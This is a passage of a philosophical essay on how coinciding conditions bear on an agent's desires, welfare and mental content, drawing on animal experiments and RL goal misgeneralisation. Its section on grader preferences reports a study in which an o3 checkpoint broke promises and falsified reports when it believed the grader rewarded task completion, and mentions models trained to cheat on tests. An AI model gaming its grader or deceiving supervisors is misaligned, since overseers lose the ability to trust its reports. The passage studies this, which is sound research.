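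Timing may also separate the parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides expected reward by when it arrives as well as by type. If the shock comes when the agent steps onto the floor and the food comes a moment later, an agent that predicts each moment separately will expect −2 and then +5. Food and shock still occur at the same sites, but at different moments. The two rewards are indistinguishable only if they arrive together or the agent learns just their sum.

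An agent with separate concepts of food and shock can still learn the wrong value for each if it only ever receives their combined reward. Pober describes the reward system as storing a value for each type of object and adding these values up. Suppose the values for food and shock both start at 0, and every error changes them by the same amount. They rise together until they add up to the total reward of 3, so the agent expects +1.5 from food and +1.5 from a shock. If desires are predictions of reward, it now desires shocks as much as food. On Arpaly and Schroeder's original theory, it may desire only food, since the shock contributes −2 to the reward it receives. A single visit to an electrified floor with no food would produce an error of −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 and start to correct the value for shock, but the agent never makes such a visit. Pober could answer that shocks belong to the parallel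 punishment system, which would learn about them from its own errors.

### Whether a visit is good for the agent

On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe this as perhaps the most popular theory of welfare. If it is true, and if the agent has a welfare at all, the content of its desires determines whether an ordinary visit to a disc is good for it:

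| What the agent desires | A visit with food and a shock |
|---|---|
| Food | success |
| Food, and also to avoid shocks | one success and one frustration |
| Food without a shock | frustration |
| Food together with a shock | success |

The agent may want food in each of the first three rows. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, argue that a person can want something without having a desire that is satisfied in exactly the cases where it happens. Someone who wants to drink milk may have no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy. Similarly, an agent that wants food may have no desire that food on a live floor would satisfy.

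The second and fourth rows can give the same total. A visit is worth 3 to an agent with a desire for food of strength 5 and an aversion to shocks of strength 2, and also to an agent with a single desire of strength 3 for the combination. Cutting the power to the floor would help the first agent by raising the value of a visit from 3 to 5, but it would frustrate the second agent's only desire.

Some versions of the theory leave out certain desires. If you want a slice of cherry pie and don't know that you are allergic to cherries, eating it satisfies your desire but isn't good for you. One version therefore counts only what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts. Chris Heathwood sets aside mere dispositions to act, like that of the man with the radios, and counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an artificial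 agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons from its basic goals to that action, but not when it acts from habit. By that test, an agent that approaches discs only because it has stored the number 3 may have no desire that counts, in which case the visit would be neither good nor bad for it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and invited the residents. A language agent's files could list getting food and avoiding shocks as separate goals even if the agent had never encountered one without the other. The agent would then have a separate vehicle for each goal, though we would still have to ask whether the words mean for the agent what they mean in English.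 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents can have a welfare without being conscious. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that their arguments don't show this and that sentience should remain a requirement.

If welfare depends on feelings, the rewards in training may matter less than they seem to. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk from 2026, proposes conditions for states that feel good or bad. Apart from being conscious, such a state must:

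1. pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or a stimulus; and
2. motivate a response that treats this thing as good or bad, such as withdrawing from a rearing cobra or no longer touching a bruise.

Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking and not cause the action directly.

Training with a reward signal need not produce a state that evaluates something as good or bad. In the simplest case, the training procedure adjusts the network according to the reward only after the network has processed an input. The reward can't affect how the network processed that input, so the network doesn't evaluate the input as good or bad. Butlin thinks a better candidate is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates possible future positions, because its evaluations affect which move the program makes, even after training has ended.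 He thinks a network that simply outputs a value for each action has something more like a feeling of motivation, since its processing ends with those values.

The agent's total of 3 is a value of this last kind. The separate −2 for the shock does better on Butlin's tentative condition, because the agent uses it to calculate the total. To meet the second condition, the −2 would also have to incline the agent to get off the floor, even if the food usually kept the agent there. So an agent that stores the separate values may be a better candidate for something like discomfort than one that behaves identically but stores only the total.

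Feelings may also combine good and bad. In *On Valence*, Carruthers describes the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a feeling as an increasingly popular candidate for the common currency of intuitive decisions. Carruthers argues that this aspect represents how good or bad something is for the organism, and is not a command such as "more of this!". If the agent had only one such feeling per visit, that feeling might represent the visit as fairly good without representing any harm.

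The agent's choices can't even show that the visit is good. Suppose approaching a disc is worth 3 to the agent, another activity 2 and staying put 0. Subtracting 10 from each gives −7, −8 and −10, and the agent will still approach the disc. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, uses this to raise a problem for theories that derive desires from choices. He imagines Bob, who hates nearly everything and chooses what he hates least, and Bob*, who loves nearly everything and chooses what he loves most. They could make all the same choices, yet Bob* wants to go running, for example, far more than Bob does.

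Williams's solution is to add felt pleasure and displeasure to the facts that determine what someone desires. This would distinguish Bob from Bob*, and could distinguish an agent that enjoys its visits to the discs from one that merely finds hunger worse than shocks. If the agent feels nothing, this solution doesn't help, because the agent's choices fit both descriptions.

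## Experiments that separate coinciding conditions

When power and food occur at the same sites, an experimenter can find out which one an agent is following by cutting the power at some sites and removing the food from others. Psychologists and AI researchers have run many experiments of this kind on animals and trained networks. Two conditions coincide while the animal learns or the network trains, and the experimenters then separate them and record which one the behaviour follows.

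### How many cases to test

An experimenter can separate food from shock by presenting each one alone. An agent that approaches only in the food test is following "food", and one that approaches only in the shock test is following "shock". If it approaches in both tests, it is following "food or shock", and if it approaches in neither, it is following "food and shock". The two tests are enough to distinguish these four rules, as long as the agent behaves consistently.

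If n conditions have always occurred together, there are 2ⁿ − 2 mixed cases, in which some of them hold and others don't. The agent could approach or stay away in each, so 2^(2ⁿ − 2) rules fit everything it has done so far. The disc, the food and the shock give six mixed cases and 64 rules. Ten conditions give 1,022 mixed cases, and nobody would test them all. Experimenters pick a few cases that separate the candidates they find plausible, so a condition nobody thought of may still coincide with the one that seems to explain the behaviour.

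Experimenters can separate coinciding conditions by changing the world, for example by cutting the power to the floor. They can also change what the agent wants or believes.

### Rats and a devalued food

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so only out of habit. In that case, each meal made pressing more likely, and nothing that drives the pressing has to represent the food. Or the rat may press because it expects a particular food and wants it. Both explanations predict that the rat will press as long as it likes the food.

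Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the coinciding conditions by changing what the rats wanted. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Psychologists usually create such an aversion by making an animal ill after it eats. Afterward, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

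In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. If pressing had been a pure habit, both groups should have pressed equally.

The test had to be run without food, because if pressing had still produced it, the rats might have stopped because pressing now had a nasty result. An animal can learn that without having expected any particular food beforehand. The control group rules out the explanation that a recent aversion makes an animal press less for anything, since both groups had an aversion. Later tests, in which the rats learned to press again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

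The same procedure could separate food from shock in the enclosure without changing the power supply. Outside the enclosure, we would give the agent an aversion to the food. We would then show it discs with neither food nor shock. It should come less often than before if it had been coming for the food, but the aversion should make no difference if it had been coming for the shock.

The experiments leave open which property of the food the rats expected. A rat that expected only a certain taste would also have pressed less, and taste had always coincided with nourishment. Habit may also have played a part in the pressing that remained, even though the groups differed.

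### Belief, desire and a pigeon

Some philosophers and psychologists would say that the rats pressed because they wanted the food and believed pressing would bring it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a strict rule they had proposed in 1990, that an explanation in terms of intentional states is warranted only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result, and that the two interact rationally. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the result, and for the belief by changing what the action brings about.

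One way to do this is an omission schedule, in which the animal gets a reward only if it doesn't respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and that pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The pecking might have come from a belief that pecking brings food, or just from the connection between the stimulus and food. During the earlier training, the bird pecked and the food came, so both explanations fitted. The omission schedule separated them:

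| What the pigeon did | What followed the stimulus | What happened to the pecking |
|---|---|---|
| pecked | no food | it died out |
| stopped pecking | food | it started again |

The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, it should have lost that belief, and getting food without pecking should not have restored it. The pecking therefore depended on the signal and not on its own results. Even so, something in the pigeon may well have stood for food to come, and on Millikan's theory that state could be a representation even if the pigeon had no belief about pecking.

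In a reply to the 1990 argument, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal might keep its belief on an omission schedule if it still got the reward some of the time, as in an experiment where chicks that kept approaching a food bowl succeeded about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this doesn't fit the cycle, in which the animal returns to its unsuccessful response after succeeding by not responding.

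Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, since someone can always save it by changing a background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give an example of how a test can mislead. Dickinson and Dawson had found that making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard they work for sucrose solution, provided that the rats have already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who tested rats without this experience might see no change and conclude that no desire for the solution is involved. Heyes and Dickinson still want some conditions under which we would give up an intentional explanation, because otherwise we could also give one for a sunflower's turning towards the light.

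Allen and Bekoff's remaining general objection is that such tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural surroundings whether or not beliefs and desires produce it, so a test has to depart from those surroundings. Both points can be right, because if a history in natural surroundings gave the pigeon's state its content, the omission schedule can't change that content, but we may still need the schedule to discover how the pigeon uses the state.

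### Crabs that give up their shells

A hermit crab will leave its shell if it receives a strong enough shock inside. This might be a reflex, or the crab might leave because the shock is worse than losing the shell. Experimenters can separate these explanations by keeping the shocks the same and varying how much the crab loses by leaving. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews several such experiments.

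In one, Mirjam Appel and Elwood gave crabs a series of one-second shocks, each stronger than the last. Some crabs lived in shells of a species they prefer, and others in shells of a less preferred species. The crabs left the preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts and the others at 14.99. In another experiment, reported in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), the voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds up to 25, and some of the crabs were in water that smelled of a predator:

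| Smell in the water | Crabs that left their shells |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| An animal that is not a predator | 80% |
| A predator | 41% |

A fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the smell of the water. But a simple mechanism could produce these results. A good shell or a predator's smell might raise the threshold at which a shock drives the crab out, without the crab having separate states that represent the harm and the danger outside. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the crabs that did leave when the water smelled of a predator left at about the same voltage as the rest.

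Better evidence comes from what crabs do after the shocks stop. Appel and Elwood gave crabs ten weak shocks and, 20 seconds after the last one, offered an empty shell to those that had stayed in their shells. These crabs approached the new shell sooner than unshocked crabs, probed it less and were more likely to move in. They behaved similarly when offered a shell 24 hours later. Elwood thinks this is a sign that they now valued their own shells less. He considers such results consistent with pain but not proof of it.

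When a crab is shocked in a dark crevice, it could associate the shock with darkness or with that particular place. Experiments on shelters also separate these two conditions. Shore crabs that could choose between two dark shelters learned to switch to the other when only one gave shocks. Crayfish and amphipods, which are small crustaceans, went into the dark more than usual after experimenters shocked them in the open. So shocks don't make these animals avoid darkness as such. However, when shore crabs could reach only one shelter at a time, shocks in one made them less likely to enter either. An animal's failure to separate two conditions may therefore reflect how the experimenter presented the choice.

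### Bees and hot sugar

The crabs were deciding whether to leave while they felt the shocks. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) looked for a trade-off that depended on learned signs of reward and harm. They let 41 bumblebees forage, one at a time, among four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, of a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After several foraging trips, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful.

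In this second stage, a bee's situation was much like the agent's in the enclosure, because one colour always came with both strong sugar and heat. But the bee had met the same colour earlier with sugar and no heat, and the groups differed in what the other colour offered, so these comparisons separate the influence of sugar from that of heat. When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating one pair reduced its share of feeding visits from 0.5 to 0.3. When the cool feeders held weaker sugar, the bees fed from the hot ones more.

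Gibbons and colleagues took several steps to separate the colour from the outcomes. They swapped the colours between bees, so a natural liking for one colour couldn't explain the results. The sugar solution had no scent, so a bee couldn't tell how strong it was without tasting it. Bees landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, which suggests that they had stopped sampling the feeders and were choosing by colour or position. The evidence is more convincing for sugar than for heat, since a bee might feel some warmth before it lands.

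The bees' choices don't show whether they stored separate values for sugar and heat or only a total for each colour. Adams and Dickinson's method could settle this. If experimenters made sugar less valuable to the bees and then showed them the colours on cold, empty feeders, only bees with separate values would change their choices at once.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this kind with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and only touching it earned a reward. They then put the coin in random places. The trained agent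 still dealt skilfully with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

This separated the coin from the end of the level, but moving right and reaching the wall still coincided. So the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and in 950 images from the game the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor followed the direction while the critic followed the wall, and there may be no single condition that the agent as a whole was following.

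These tests also don't settle what the actor's states were about. On a theory like Millikan's, a state that drives the agent to the right could still mean that there is a coin on the right, because only the coin explains why moving right earned rewards in training. The state would then be false in most of the test levels. On a theory like Neander's, the content depends on what the network responded to, which seems to have been something about direction. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation because it departs from the designers' intended goal. This is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it doesn't decide between the two theories.

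Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. A few exceptions to a coincidence during training can therefore have a large effect on what an agent learns.

### Colour and shape in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the red line didn't block its way. Colour and shape had led to the same rewards in training, so the preference for colour must have come from how the network learned.

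Brown and Young (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. When they scored the objects using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted its preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

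Here shape usually had more influence than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. The cross had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Earlier training also continued to affect behaviour, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds.

To predict such preferences, Brown and Young use a model they call latent policy gradients. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features, faster for the more salient ones, until the sum reaches a target. In their fitted model, the salience of cross is 8.88, that of red is 4.52 and that of diamond is 3.50, and the target is 1.43. If we ignore the model's small starting values and the effects of one feature on another, training on a red cross gives

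cross: 1.43 × 8.88/(8.88 + 4.52) = 0.95

red: 1.43 × 4.52/(8.88 + 4.52) = 0.48

Now suppose that another agent first trains on a red diamond. Red is already worth 0.81 to this agent when it starts on the red cross, so there is a gap of only 0.63 to fill, and cross gets about two-thirds of that:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
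| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.43 |

The first and last agents pursue a red cross equally well. But the simplified model predicts that, given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, the first will usually choose the cross and the last the ring. Brown and Young found this pattern in real agents. Agents trained on a red diamond before the red cross valued the cross shape much less than agents trained only on the red cross.

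The full model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in about 88% of clear cases. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less overall than it does in this example. All the agents had the same type of network and learned by the same algorithm, so the preference for shape may not hold for agents with other networks or algorithms.

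### What the grader rewards

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often use an automated grader to score its answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score will act the same way as one that aims to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two aims by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI.

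They started with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. The procedure was as follows:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world where the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
2. Generate a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
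4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but not how any AI model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate.

In early trials, the experimenters changed the models' beliefs about only one party. This didn't work because a model that learned that the grader liked a style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership must support it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents this inference.

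Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

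The experimenters then turned to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, their preferences were reversed. The table gives the proportion of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
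|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

To check the method, the experimenters trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The method also gave sensible results for two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. Both sided with the grader more than the original models did. In one of them, the average difference in a matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage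 points.

A third party's wishes may still coincide with the grader's or the users'. Højmark and colleagues mention OpenAI's published rules for its models as a possible influence they didn't measure. And in separate tests that stated the preferences in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only its choice would have concluded that it cared more about users than graders.

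### Whether the test changes the agent

Even an experiment that cleanly separates the conditions shows only how an agent is disposed to behave at the time of the test. To conclude anything about the agent's earlier state, we have to assume that neither the test nor the preparation for it created the disposition.

Testing can change the disposition being tested, but this is easier to avoid with networks than with animals. A rat that presses a lever and gets no food is already learning that the lever doesn't deliver any, so Adams and Dickinson had to compare two groups under the same conditions. Researchers can turn off a network's learning and run it through thousands of test cases without changing it. They can also load a saved checkpoint to test a disposition the network had months earlier.

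Højmark and colleagues gave up part of this advantage when they trained the models on documents. They acknowledge that this training produces a new model, while their conclusions are about the original. Their results also suggest that the training had an unintended effect. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke promises much less often than the checkpoint had before this training, whatever the documents said about the grader. The experimenters suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies removes any effect they share, but it can't remove one that depends on which documents a copy was trained on.

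### Doubts about attributing goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether an agent is directed towards a goal. Their main example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another detail to our description of the goal, and the mouse's behaviour may fit the description with or without that detail.

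A common way to measure goal-directedness is to ask how well we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a certain goal. Somebody has to specify that goal first. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the result describes how well a model fits the agent, not a property the agent has by itself.

They also doubt that we can find an agent's goals by examining its internals. A mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to identify which task a network had learned from its parameters alone. These programs did no better than chance.

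That experiment is weaker than it looks, because networks can do the same task with very different parameters. A program may therefore fail to recognise the task even though each network has learned something definite. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably show the difference quickly.

Separation tests also suggest an answer to the problem of detail. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese in general or this kind in particular, we can offer it another kind. The experimenter chooses which alternatives to test but does not decide what the mouse does. Similarly, the CoinRun agent went through the wall 114 times out of 114, however we interpret its behavior.

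Rajcic and Søgaard can reply that the list of details never ends, so some descriptions of the goal will always fit equally well. This is true, and resembles Kripke's challenge about "plus" and "quus". But we can rule out some goals without narrowing them down to one. The CoinRun tests give us good reason to deny that the actor was heading for the coin, even if "move right" is only one of many descriptions that remain.

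Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful in practice even if the notion is elusive in theory, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They propose studying agents in realistic simulations to see how their behaviour changes under different constraints, without assuming that the agents have mental states. Researchers could include constraints that separate a coin from the end of a level, or a grader's wishes from a user's, and report which one the behaviour followed without calling it a goal.

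## Properties that coincide in every possible case

Having three sides and having three angles coincide in every possible closed, straight-sided figure. The sides of a figure with n sides have 2n ends, and two ends meet at each angle, so the figure has n angles. An experimenter can separate a coin from the end of a level by moving it, but can't separate these two properties, because no such figure could have three sides and four angles.

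Suppose an agent approaches triangles because an inner state, T, becomes active when it sees one. The tests that could distinguish food from shock can't distinguish three sides from three angles. T correlates equally well with three-sided and three-angled closed figures, whatever mixture of shapes the agent meets, and no ancestor could have found a figure of one kind that wasn't also of the other. Neander's causal test depends on whether a triangle would still have activated T if it had lacked only its three angles, but it could not have lacked them and kept its three sides. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any claim about what would happen in an impossible case is trivially true, so it is true both that the figure would still have activated T and that it would not.

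### A machine that sorts wires

In 1982, Sober described a machine that seems to respond to angles and not to sides. Marshall (2022) examines the case in detail in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*. A shape detector in the machine first lets a piece of wire through only if it is a closed figure with straight sides. An angle counter then lets the wire out only if it has three angles. Sober thought that a triangular wire comes out because it has three angles, not because it has three sides. If so, the two properties have different effects and cannot be the same property.

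The machine's parts make this plausible. A wire bent into an open figure with four sides has three angles, so the angle counter would let it out. If you join its ends, it has four angles and the counter stops it. We can compare Sober's machine with one that has a side counter in place of the angle counter:

| Wire | Sides | Angles | Angle counter alone | Side counter alone | Either whole machine |
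|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, three sides | 3 | 3 | passes | passes | passes |
| Open, four sides | 4 | 3 | passes | stops | stops |
| Open, three sides | 3 | 2 | stops | passes | stops |
| Closed, four sides | 4 | 4 | stops | stops | stops |

The counters disagree about the open wires, but the whole machines agree about every wire.

Marshall replies that Sober confuses two facts that jointly cause something with a single fact that combines them. The wire gets past the shape detector because it is closed and straight-sided, and past the counter because it has three angles. Sober's argument requires that the combined fact, that the wire is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, is also a cause, and that the corresponding fact about three sides is not. Marshall doubts that the combined fact causes anything, since it includes more than either detector responds to. And if a combined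 fact is a cause whenever its parts are, someone who thinks the facts about sides and angles are identical can say that the fact about sides is a cause too. The fact about sides also passes a counterfactual test, since one of the detectors would have stopped the wire if it had not been a closed straight-sided figure with three sides.

This is a good reply to Sober's conclusion about properties. But Marshall accepts that being closed and having three angles jointly cause the output, while being closed and having three sides do not. So there is a real difference between the two machines, and it lies in their parts.

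### One content for both

Marshall defends the view that two facts are identical if and only if they hold in exactly the same possible cases. Stalnaker held this view in *Inquiry*, where the content of a belief is the set of possible cases in which the belief is true. A closed figure has three sides in exactly the possible cases where it has three angles. On this view, "three sides" and "three angles" therefore describe the same content, so T isn't indeterminate between them.

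This view fits well with theories that explain content by correlations, selection or dispositions, all of which compare cases. But it treats some beliefs as identical that seem different. A child, for example, may believe that a figure has three sides and have no opinion about its angles. Mathematics is a harder problem for the view. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible cases, so on this view "2 + 2 = 4" has the same content as the most difficult theorem, and anyone who believes one believes the other.

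Stalnaker answered that someone who doesn't know a mathematical truth doesn't know which content a sentence expresses. This is plausible for a child who hasn't learned the word "angle", but less so for someone who understands both words and still has to count the ends of the sides to see that the numbers match. It is also hard to apply to an animal without language.

Another option is to make the structure of a thought part of its content. *Whats structure got to do with it* (2023) describes a simple language in which everything is red, yellow or green, and square, circular or triangular. If "grellow" means yellow or green, and "circtangular" means circular or triangular, then "neither red nor square" and "grellow and circtangular" express the same property. The two phrases differ in how complex they are to think with, and we could build this complexity into the proposition.

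Marshall points out a problem with treating facts in general as having parts that correspond to the words in a sentence. On that view, "this wire is self-identical" and "this wire is identical to this wire" state different facts, though they seem to state the same one. Facts might instead be structured like pictures, and any picture of a closed wire with three angles also shows three sides.

### What an agent needs to think of sides but not angles

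Fodor held that we think in inner symbols that combine much as words do. The thought that a figure has three sides contains a symbol for sides, while the thought that it has three angles contains a symbol for angles. Even if the two thoughts are true in exactly the same cases, they can lead to different conclusions because the mind draws inferences from the symbols. Fodor can therefore distinguish the thoughts without requiring finer contents.

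To represent a triangle's angles but not its sides, an agent needs the right kind of vehicle. If the vehicle, T, is something like a drawing of a triangle, it shows both. Recognising triangles by counting their angles, as Sober's machine does, isn't enough either. If T's only effect is to make the agent approach, the agent can't use the count for anything else, so we could hardly say that it thinks about angles, even though it detects triangles by them.

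To think of a triangle's sides and not its angles, an agent would need:

1. a state, SIDE, that stands for sides, including the sides of open figures;
2. states for numbers and for being closed, which it can combine with SIDE;
3. a thought about triangles that contains SIDE, so that this part affects what the agent infers or does; and
4. no state that stands for angles in the same way.

Suppose the agent copies wire figures using sticks for the sides and joints for the angles. Copying a triangle takes three sticks and three joints, so the number of pieces it fetches doesn't show which feature it is counting. An open figure with four sides takes four sticks and three joints. If the agent always fetches the right number of sticks but never learns how many joints it needs, this is evidence that it can represent sides and not angles.

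We would still have to show that the agent uses SIDE when it thinks about triangles. We could teach it, using single straight sticks, that sides are often hot. If its thought about triangles contains SIDE, it should become wary of triangles without having touched a hot one. An agent whose thought contains only a symbol for angles would have no such reason to be wary. We would also need to rule out the possibility that the agent is wary only because a triangle looks rather like three sticks.

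This test changes what the agent expects of sides. It can't separate three-sided closed figures from three-angled ones, since they are always the same figures, but open figures have sides without an equal number of angles. A theory based on selection, use or causes can therefore appeal to open figures to explain why SIDE is about sides. The content of the whole thought then depends on its parts and how they combine.

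Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suggests another way to distinguish contents, by generally assigning different contents to different vehicles. For example, different cells in a frog's retina send its tongue to different places. Saying that each cell means "there is a fly at this particular place" explains more about the frog's success than saying that they all mean "there is a fly nearby".

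This principle doesn't separate two thoughts about triangles, one containing SIDE and the other a symbol for angles. Shea applies it to states that exclude one another, such as the different settings of a single stage of processing, but the two thoughts can be active together. States that can be active together may share a content, as when the visual system represents an object's location more than once. Moreover, the frog's cells can correlate with different conditions because flies appear in different places, but nothing can correlate with three-sided closed figures more strongly than with three-angled ones. The difference between the two thoughts therefore has to come from the symbols they contain.

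### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) raised a related problem about reference. A linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and guesses that the word means "rabbit". But it might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are momentary slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever one of these is present, so are the other two, so "There is a gavagai here" is true in the same possible cases on all three readings.

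The things themselves are different, however. A rabbit isn't its ear, and it lasts longer than any of its stages. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" don't have the same extension, since one rabbit has many parts. The cases in which the whole sentence is true don't determine which things the word applies to.

Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, explains that causal theories of reference don't easily solve this problem, because anything causally connected to a rabbit is usually connected to its parts and stages too. Likewise, a fly can't trigger the frog's signal or feed the frog unless undetached fly parts are also present. Pulling off a wing wouldn't produce an undetached fly part without a fly, because the wing would then be detached.

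Gareth Evans looked instead at how "rabbit" combines with other words. If it applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does "white" apply to in "white rabbit"? Evans considered three answers:

- If "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot gives us a "white rabbit", because the foot is white and is a rabbit part.
- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right, but "white house" comes out wrong.
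- If it applies to parts of any white thing, white houses are no longer a problem, but the brown rabbit's foot is, because it is part of a white thing, namely the foot itself.

Fodor's test uses the word "ear". The sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is false. But it would be true if "rabbit" applied to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to undetached parts of ears, because both words would then apply to a rabbit's ear, counting the whole ear as one of its own parts.

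These tests show that you can't reinterpret "rabbit" as applying to rabbit parts and leave the interpretation of every other word unchanged, but, as Evans acknowledged, a consistent alternative may still exist. Williams sets out such alternatives in detail for a part of English that includes tense and talk of what is possible. If "rabbit" applies to momentary stages, for example, we can interpret "the rabbit was running" as being about a related earlier stage. Evans thought that we should also prefer simpler interpretations, which gives us a reason to choose rabbits even if the alternatives work.

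We can't apply Evans's or Fodor's test to a frog that has only one signal for prey, because the frog would need to represent colours or body parts and combine these with its representation of the prey. Without those abilities, nothing it does depends on whether the signal is about flies or undetached fly parts, and the distinction may exist only in our language.

### Fred and his neighbour

A person can also think about a single thing in two ways. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) imagine that Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. His two beliefs are about that man and are true in the same cases, but only one upsets him.

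Followers of Gottlob Frege explain this with a second aspect of content, the mode of presentation, or the way a thought presents what it is about. Richard Kimberly Heck, partly following Fodor, appeals instead to relations between beliefs. Fred's belief that Clemens has died shares a symbol with his belief that Clemens is his neighbour, so he can infer that his neighbour has died. His belief about Twain contains a different symbol.

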